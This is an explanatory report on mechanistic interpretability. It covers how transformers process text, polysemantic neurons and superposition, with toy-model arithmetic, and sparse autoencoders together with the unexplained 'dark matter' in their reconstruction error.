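# Anomalies in neural network internals that later became major findings

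## What can be seen inside a neural network, and what counts as an anomaly?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or a picture, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its designers choose the form of the arithmetic and a training procedure. Training then sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the arithmetic. A large language model has billions of them. People therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, opens with this point.

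Anyone who has the weights can run the network, stop it at any step and print every number in it, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. The field that studies this problem is called mechanistic interpretability, and some early inspections went well. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. A year or two later, researchers who examined individual neurons in text networks found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

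Other observations did not fit this picture, including neurons that each responded to unrelated objects, a few enormous numbers among thousands of small ones, and heavy attention on punctuation. Several of these oddities later led to central results about how networks store and route information. Understanding them requires some knowledge of how a network processes text.

### One short text through a transformer

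Most of the cases come from the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It is still the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." to LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta with about seven billion weights.

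A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word and every full stop counts as one token, the example has eight. Many models also add tokens that stand for nothing in the text. BERT, a language model from Google, places a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input and uses that token's final vector to classify the whole text (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A second token, [SEP], separates two texts and also closes the input (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, *What Does BERT Look At?*, 2019). The LLaMA2 tokenizer can add a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of the text. In transformers for images, the tokens are small patches of the image.

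The model then looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. In LLaMA2-7B d is 4,096, and in the smaller version of BERT it is 768. Each layer changes this vector, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. For the eight-token example, the hidden states in LLaMA2-7B contain 32,768 numbers after each layer, and about a million over its 32 layers.

Each layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. From each token's hidden state a head computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores token j for the benefit of token i by multiplying the query of i with the key of j, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into weights:

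score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

Here dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens that token i can draw on. The head's result for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V.

The weights are all positive and must sum to one. Suppose a head processing "warm" gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to "Summer", "is" and "warm". The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three scores fall by ten, the weights stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A head therefore cannot give a low weight to everything, since any weight one token loses goes to the others. In a model that predicts text from left to right, such as LLaMA2, a token can draw only on itself and earlier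 tokens, so "Summer", the first token, puts all its weight on itself. BERT uses the context on both sides of a token.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the original design it stretches the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Newer models use a smoother function in place of the cut-off at zero, but the stretching and compressing remain.

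Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. With h₁ for the first vector of a token and Fᵢ for the i-th block, the rule in most current models is

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(norm(hᵢ))

and therefore any hidden state equals the first vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one block writes into the sum stays there unless a later block adds something that cancels it. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

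The "norm" in the formula is a rescaling step that keeps training stable. Its common modern form is RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write as

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (In practice a learned scale for each dimension follows, which they fold into the next matrix.) Whatever the length of the hidden state, the block receives a vector of length √d. The four numbers (1, 1, 1, 1) pass through unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1000) becomes roughly (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2).

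LayerNorm, the older form, subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), on the hypothesis that subtracting the mean contributes little. Across several tasks, they measured comparable quality and running times 7% to 64% shorter than LayerNorm's. When the mean is zero, the two methods give the same result apart from the learned shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families as using RMSNorm.

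The position of this step has changed too. The 2017 design normalized after each addition, whereas modern models normalize at the entrance to each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. This matters for several of the cases because each block now receives a rescaled copy of the running sum, while the sum itself is not rescaled and can retain large numbers.

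### Neurons, dimensions, directions and activations

Papers use the terms "neuron", "dimension" and "activation" differently, which causes some confusion between the cases. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for a value just after the non-linear step inside a feed-forward block, where the vector has the most entries. A dimension, or channel, is one coordinate of the hidden state, the same coordinate for every token. An activation is the value of one dimension for one token.

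A direction is a fixed mixture of dimensions, for example 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. Multiplying a hidden state by a direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products measures how much of that mixture the hidden state contains. Many researchers now look for meaning in directions before they look in single neurons. They call what a direction represents, such as "this text is in French", a feature.

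Here are the values for five of the example's tokens in four dimensions. The numbers are invented, but their sizes are realistic. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured a largest magnitude of 1,264 and a median of 0.4 in LLaMA2-13B.

| Token | Dimension A | Dimension B | Dimension C | Dimension D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.3 | 7.2 | 1,260 | −0.4 |
| is | −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| warm | 0.4 | 8.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
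| . (full stop) | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Winter | −0.2 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Dimension B is extreme as a whole because its values are large for every token, though no single activation is extreme. Dimension C is ordinary for four out of five tokens and has one extreme activation, at "Summer". Averaging over tokens can hide this difference. The average magnitude is about 7 in column B and about 252 in column C, so someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that both dimensions are unusual, C much more so, and would miss that C's high average comes from a single token.

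### Perplexity, quantization and ablation

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Sun, Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for LLaMA2-7B on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which is about equivalent, on average, to choosing among five or six equally likely tokens at each step.

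Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as eight instead of sixteen, to save memory and time. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the stored numbers are approximations.

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Researchers overwrite the part's activations with a reference value, usually zero or the average over many texts. Overwriting with zero tests whether the network needs the part at all, while overwriting with the average tests whether it needs the part's variation from one text to the next. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage with that from ablating random parts of the same size, which is sensible because almost any interference may harm a network. Ablation can also mean training a second model with one ingredient of the training setup removed or changed, then comparing the two models.

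### What counts as an anomaly

In this report, an anomaly is a repeatable observation inside a network that the accepted account at the time did not predict or explain. This excludes a strange number that appears in only one run. It also excludes a strange answer from a chatbot, because that is an observation of the network's behaviour, not its internals. An observation stops being an anomaly once a good theory predicts it.

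The residual stream is an unusually clear example because the accepted account of it was mathematical. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match would leave the network's behaviour the same but change all its coordinates. (LayerNorm weakens this argument slightly, since subtracting the mean singles out one direction.) Nothing in the design gives any single dimension a special role, so a large feature should spread over all of them, with about 1/√d of its size in each (1/64 for d = 4,096). By this argument, dimensions like B and C in the table should not exist, but measurements show that they do. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from this conflict between theory and measurement. The argument does not apply to neurons, because the non-linear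 step acts on each neuron separately and rotating them would change the computation. There was therefore some reason to hope that single neurons would have single meanings.

In other cases, the accepted view was less definite. Clark and colleagues write that attention weights can be viewed as governing how important each token is for the next representation of the current one. Heavy attention to a full stop is puzzling under that interpretation, but perhaps less so under another. How surprising an anomaly seems therefore depends partly on how firmly people held the view it contradicts.

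Four anomalies have left the longest trail:

- Polysemantic neurons respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input.
- Outlier dimensions are the few dimensions of the hidden state whose values are unusually large for most tokens; papers on quantization call them outlier features.
- Attention sinks are tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever their meaning, often the first token in the text.
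- Massive activations are single activations thousands of times larger than the median, at very few tokens and in fixed dimensions.

After someone first reports an anomaly, three more things may happen, which accounts of a discovery often conflate. Other people may confirm the pattern by finding it in other models and on other inputs. Someone may explain which computations produce the pattern, preferably with an explanation that has survived an ablation or retraining experiment. Engineers may also build, compress or inspect models differently because of the finding, and this can happen before anyone has explained the mechanism. By March 2026, attention sinks and massive activations had consequences for quantization, for pruning (deleting weights that a model can do without) and for the handling of long texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list those consequences in a paper that still describes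 the two patterns' functional roles, and the causal relationship between them, as unclear from earlier work.

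## Why do some neurons respond to unrelated things?

Researchers who hoped that each neuron had one meaning usually ran many inputs through a network and looked at which activated a given neuron most. If the top images all showed wheels, the neuron was presumably a wheel detector. Between 2013 and 2020, several groups using this method or variations on it reported results that did not fit the idea of one meaning per neuron.

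### The early reports

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single neurons with random directions as a control. Each direction was a random mixture of all the neurons in a layer. In both a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the images that scored highest on a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that scored highest on a single neuron. For example, the highest-scoring images for one random direction were digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that most of the information about meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual neurons.

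This conclusion now looks too strong. They judged rows of top images by eye, which is a lenient test. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that many mixed neurons appear to have one meaning until one also looks at the inputs that activate them weakly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that activate chosen parts of a network, cites a later comparison by Bau, Zhou and colleagues in which neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. The article reports the same experience, but adds that random directions often seemed interpretable too. Neurons are therefore somewhat special, but each does not necessarily have one meaning.

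Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found neurons that seemed to combine unrelated concepts while they were trying to improve a method for generating images that strongly activate a neuron. They wanted to stop the method from blending different views of the same thing. For example, the output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront, so they called it multifaceted. An output neuron's facets all belong to one category, but some neurons in the hidden layers just before the output seemed to combine quite different concepts, which to their knowledge nobody had reported. The image generated for one of these neurons looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 images that activated that neuron most included both, along with whales and sharks, so perhaps it detected "something underwater".

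Nguyen and colleagues suggested that their method might have failed to separate the facets cleanly, or that the neurons might really combine unrelated things because the network uses them to classify many types of image. Two other visualization methods did not settle the question, which the team left to future research.

*Feature Visualization* reported that neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, responded to cats, foxes and cars. The article called this a strange mixture of ideas and took it as a sign that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that it wasn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the images they generated to activate it contained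 whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle to their plan to read a network's algorithms from its weights, because one weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues' most informative case was a neuron in layer mixed4c of the same network that detected cars by responding to wheels below windows. In the next layer, they found no pure car detector. The network had spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Because it had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing cannot be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs. They named this superposition, and proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely occur together.

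Polysemantic neurons are also common in language models. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects several reports of them. Geva and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia family of models and recovered some concepts cleanly from combinations of a few such neurons. The recovery result is more useful for the superposition hypothesis because it implies that the information is still separable after mixing.

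### A model small enough to check

Olah and colleagues had inferred superposition from one circuit in one network. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted to show that training can produce superposition. They trained networks on data they had generated, so they knew the true features.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network that tolerates small overlaps can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions.

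Their model takes a list x of n features, compresses it into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and tries to restore it with the same weights:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, so the restored value of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

In this sum the term with j = i carries the feature itself, and all the other terms are interference. In the data each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

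L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but each overlap between features raises the second. In a linear model, the reduction from an extra feature never outweighs the increase from its overlaps, so the model keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

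With the ReLU, the number of features the model stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features and five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the model kept the five most important, as a linear model would. As the features became sparser, the model stored additional ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. When the data was very sparse, all the features overlapped.

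### Five features in two dimensions

"Toy Models of Superposition" found that one arrangement is a regular pentagon, with five vectors of length 1 spaced 72° apart in a plane. Each vector has a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 with the other two.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five restored values are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero without changing feature 1. A bias of −0.31 removes the two positive errors, but also reduces feature 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can correct this reduction. If each vector has a squared length of 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, features 2 and 5 become 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0 and feature 1 becomes 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, so the recovery is exact.

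However, this recovers a feature exactly only when the feature is at full strength. A feature with value 0.5 comes back as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes back as zero. This is presumably why the trained models use only a slight negative bias and somewhat longer vectors, even though this leaves a little interference.

The arrangement fails when two features are active together. With the same weights, and each active feature at 1, the outputs are:

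| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, the model exaggerates both. In the last row, both active features vanish and feature 2, which was absent, appears. A better output step could not fix this error, because vectors 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along vector 2, so the compressed state is the same as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.62.

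Sparsity matters because it makes these collisions rare. In one of the pentagon experiments, each of the five features was active 5% of the time, so about 20% of inputs contained exactly one active feature and only about 2% contained more. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would contain more than one.

### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

A feature can have its own dimension, share one, or not be represented. Elhage and colleagues studied the transitions between these outcomes using two features and one dimension. The natural choices for the weight matrix W are [1, 0], which drops the second feature, [0, 1], which drops the first, and [1, −1], which stores both in opposite directions.

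If both features have importance 1 and are active with probability p, a model that drops one and always guesses its average has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. A model that stores both makes errors only when both are active, and its expected loss is p²/3. Storing both is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. An extra feature with a tenth of the importance is worth storing only if it is active less than 16% of the time. At the threshold, the best weights jump from one setting to the other, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change, as in physics. They saw similar boundaries when they trained ten models for each combination of importance and sparsity.

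Larger toy models produced regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. The measured values clustered at a few such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. Features that tended to occur together settled at right angles where possible, whereas features that never occurred together settled in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes almost too elegant to be true and suspected that they were partly peculiar to the toy model. They also wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

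*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains the three outcomes as the division of a limited budget. It calls the fraction Dᵢ a feature's capacity. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to no more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions would benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would benefit it more than that even when it already has a whole dimension, and it gets none if even the first small amount would benefit it less.

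"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" uses a toy model that computes a weighted sum of squared features to solve for the boundaries between features that get their own dimension, features that share one, and features that are ignored. The boundaries depend on the features' kurtosis k, which is the average fourth power of a feature with mean zero and variance one. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and high for sparse features. At 3 or below, no features share. Above 3, features share a dimension if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold set by the total budget of dimensions. A feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes one fixed size, positive or negative, has a kurtosis of 20, so such features share if their importance is between about a tenth of the threshold and the threshold. This is an account of superposition that explains why a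 network might contain clean and mixed neurons side by side.

### A test on a trained language model

If superposition occurs in real networks, a layer should contain more meaningful directions than neurons, and each direction should rarely be active. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such directions in a one-layer language model whose feed-forward block has 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

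They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector of neuron activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ are the directions and fᵢ(x) is the strength of direction i for this input, which is zero for most directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained sets of 512 to 131,072 directions on eight billion activation vectors. They focused on a set of 4,096, which has eight directions for every neuron.

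One direction responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the direction was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron behaved similarly, and the one whose activations correlated best with the direction responded to a mixture of languages other than English. Removing the direction's contribution made the model predict Arabic text worse, so the model was using it. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar direction, with a correlation of 0.91.

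Bricken and colleagues had chosen such examples because they were easy to check. For a broader comparison, one of them scored 162 directions and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, using inputs from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score for directions was 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron. They also asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to predict from a written explanation which tokens a direction or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for directions and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

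The researchers then replaced the real activations with the reconstruction from the 4,096 directions. This increased the loss by 21% as much as setting the whole block to zero did, so the directions recovered 79% of the block's contribution. With 131,072 directions, the figure rose to 94.5%. What these reconstructions leave out later became a research subject. As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting directions responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The structure they had found in the original model therefore did not come from the text alone.

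The evidence for superposition is that so many of the directions were specific and affected the output in ways that matched their apparent meaning. The number of directions is not itself evidence, because the researchers choose it before training. The scored sample was small and the scorer was an author, but the scoring was blind, so a gap between 0 and 12 is hard to attribute to bias. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which appeared shortly before, independently reached similar results by applying the same approach to other language models, including ones with several layers.

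### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest case, which Scherlis and colleagues mention, a layer of two neurons represents two features at right angles to each other, with both directions rotated by 45° from the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

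Bricken and colleagues found another exception when they tried to build models without superposition. They forced the activations to be so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. In their example of why this happens, four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly for A and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. They concluded that the usual training objective for language models will generally favour polysemantic neurons, and gave up trying to design models without them.

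Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least one neuron for every feature. Weights are random before training, so several features may start out closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then preserve this arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. Such accidents need not be rare. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. A wider network would have fewer such pairs, but might still have some.

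Some apparent cases may result from how researchers measure neurons' responses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to respond to two concepts because both use the same word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may simply respond to the word. A neuron may also be counted as polysemantic because it responds to something that two classes of text have in common. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the most active 30% of neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for each class in several datasets, and counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was in this group for more than one class. The overlap between positive and negative film reviews exceeded 60%, but many of the shared neurons may respond to English text or to film reviews in general.

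### Superposition in large models

The most ambitious recent claim connects superposition to scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) modified the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to control the amount of superposition directly, by changing how training shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors.

With weak superposition, the model stored only the most frequent features. Its loss came from the features it left out, so how fast the loss fell as the width m grew depended on how frequent those features were. With strong superposition, the model stored all the features, and its loss came from their overlaps. When many vectors share m dimensions, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves this part of the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not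 for the most unequal ones.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores. The squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m raised to an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

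The agreement is suggestive but does not settle the cause. Random vectors would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so that measurement does not show that training arranged the vectors in a special way. The loss exponent is stronger evidence, but the toy model has no attention or feed-forward blocks, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge should contribute their own losses. They argue, without testing it, that the two contributions are probably balanced in current models and fall at similar rates. They also did not study why language models end up with strong superposition.

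These output vectors must nevertheless be in superposition, because the 50,000 vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens cannot all be at right angles to one another in a few thousand dimensions. Their overlaps can still be small. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives about 0.015 as the lowest possible value of the largest overlap, far below the overlaps in the pentagon.

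It is less clear why neurons inside large models respond to unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are well documented, and superposition is the best-supported general explanation for them, but these studies do not measure how many of them it explains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a stricter standard of proof. A researcher must use a stated method to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, and must show that the features' directions are not at right angles. Labeling individual neurons cannot meet this standard, no matter how many are labeled. Bricken and colleagues came much closer by extracting 4,096 directions from 512 neurons, but their reconstruction was incomplete and they took no position on whether the model is really composed of such features.

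## What have sparse autoencoders left unexplained?

Even the largest sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained did not fully reproduce the activations it was trained on. In 2024, researchers began to study the part of activations that sparse autoencoders miss, which became known as "dark matter", but there is still no agreed explanation for it.

### The error and how to measure it

A sparse autoencoder computes the strengths of its directions from an activation vector x, then uses them to rebuild x:

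f(x) = σ(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b

The columns of W_dec are the directions, b and b_enc are learned shifts, and σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(f(x))

where S is the sparsity penalty, for Bricken and colleagues the sum of the strengths. Of two later designs, TopK keeps only the k largest strengths and needs no penalty, while JumpReLU keeps every strength above a learned threshold and penalizes the number that remain. In each case the reconstruction error is the vector x − x̂.

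Like Bricken and colleagues, researchers often compare the damage from replacing x with x̂ to the damage from replacing it with zeros. This can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and that it rises to 12 with zeros in the residual stream and to 2.3 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder then "recovers" 97% of the loss, although perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 10. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, who had studied how autoencoders scale, agreed that the comparison with zeros gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, so the conversion into compute is uncertain.

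The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders looked unusually harmful as well as large. In an experiment described in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), Wes Gurnee replaced activations with either their reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. In GPT-2's residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. Two follow-up studies replaced the random error with a step in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. Networks are presumably insensitive to most random directions, which would make random noise too weak a baseline. The reconstruction errors are still harmful, but they may be no worse than other errors that stay within the range of normal activations.

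### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah used the phrase "dark matter" for features that sparse autoencoders don't extract. His team had extracted 13 million features from a Claude model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He thought that features below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to extract, and that they might be the vast majority.

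Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the variance in activations that an autoencoder fails to explain, which they can measure. This variance need not reflect how many features the autoencoder has missed. Missing a feature that appears once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, though missing a very large number of such features might add a noticeable amount.

Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a sparse autoencoder's error falls along a power law as it gains directions, but the best fit includes a constant that no increase in size would remove. They speculated that activations contain a denser component, perhaps something like random noise, that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture.

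### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues examined how existing autoencoders reconstructed activation vectors from three open language models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 vectors from texts, fitted a linear function on 150,000 of them to predict the error vector from the activation vector, and tested it on the rest.

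A linear function of the autoencoder's input x explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. This is surprising because training should have pushed the autoencoder to capture such a regular pattern. One possible reason is that the autoencoder is missing whole features. If it has no direction for a feature y, a unit vector orthogonal to all the other features, the part of x it misses is (x · y)y, which is a linear function of x.

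The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x, so reconstructions that were too short can't be the whole explanation. If they were, the error would be a fixed fraction of x and the similarity would be close to 1.

Wider autoencoders, which had more directions but about the same number active at once, had a smaller linearly predictable error. The rest of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as width increased in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers. Large and small autoencoders also made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens.

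To account for this, they split the error into three parts:

x − x̂ = absent features + dense part + introduced error

Absent features are directions the autoencoder has not learned. The dense part is whatever in x is not a sparse sum of directions. Introduced error arises when the autoencoder assigns the wrong strengths or directions to the features it has learned. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable error consists mostly of absent features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

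They tested the method on artificial activations made from an autoencoder's own outputs, because they knew exactly which directions these contained. They added noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates of the two had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. The method did not work as expected when they built the artificial activations from random directions, so it relies on the learned directions being arranged much like the network's real features.

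The other tests gave mixed support. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its directions were about five points less interpretable. Both differences were in the expected direction but small. A slower, more careful method of choosing the strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. That error therefore probably comes mainly from the directions, or from the assumption that directions are enough, rather than from poorly chosen strengths. Both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

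### Rare features

Features that an autoencoder has not learned certainly explain part of its error. Engels and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders learn features for cities, foods or chemical elements in an order predictable from how often each occurs. The linear error also shrinks in wider autoencoders, which fits this explanation. *Decoding Dark Matter*, another 2024 paper, therefore used specialized autoencoders for rare concepts.

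But rarity does not explain the constant. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated their curves to much larger autoencoders, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some of the linear error would also remain. This assumes that the nonlinear error stays constant beyond the sizes they measured.

### Features that are not single directions

In an earlier paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. The days of the week, for example, lie in order around a circle.

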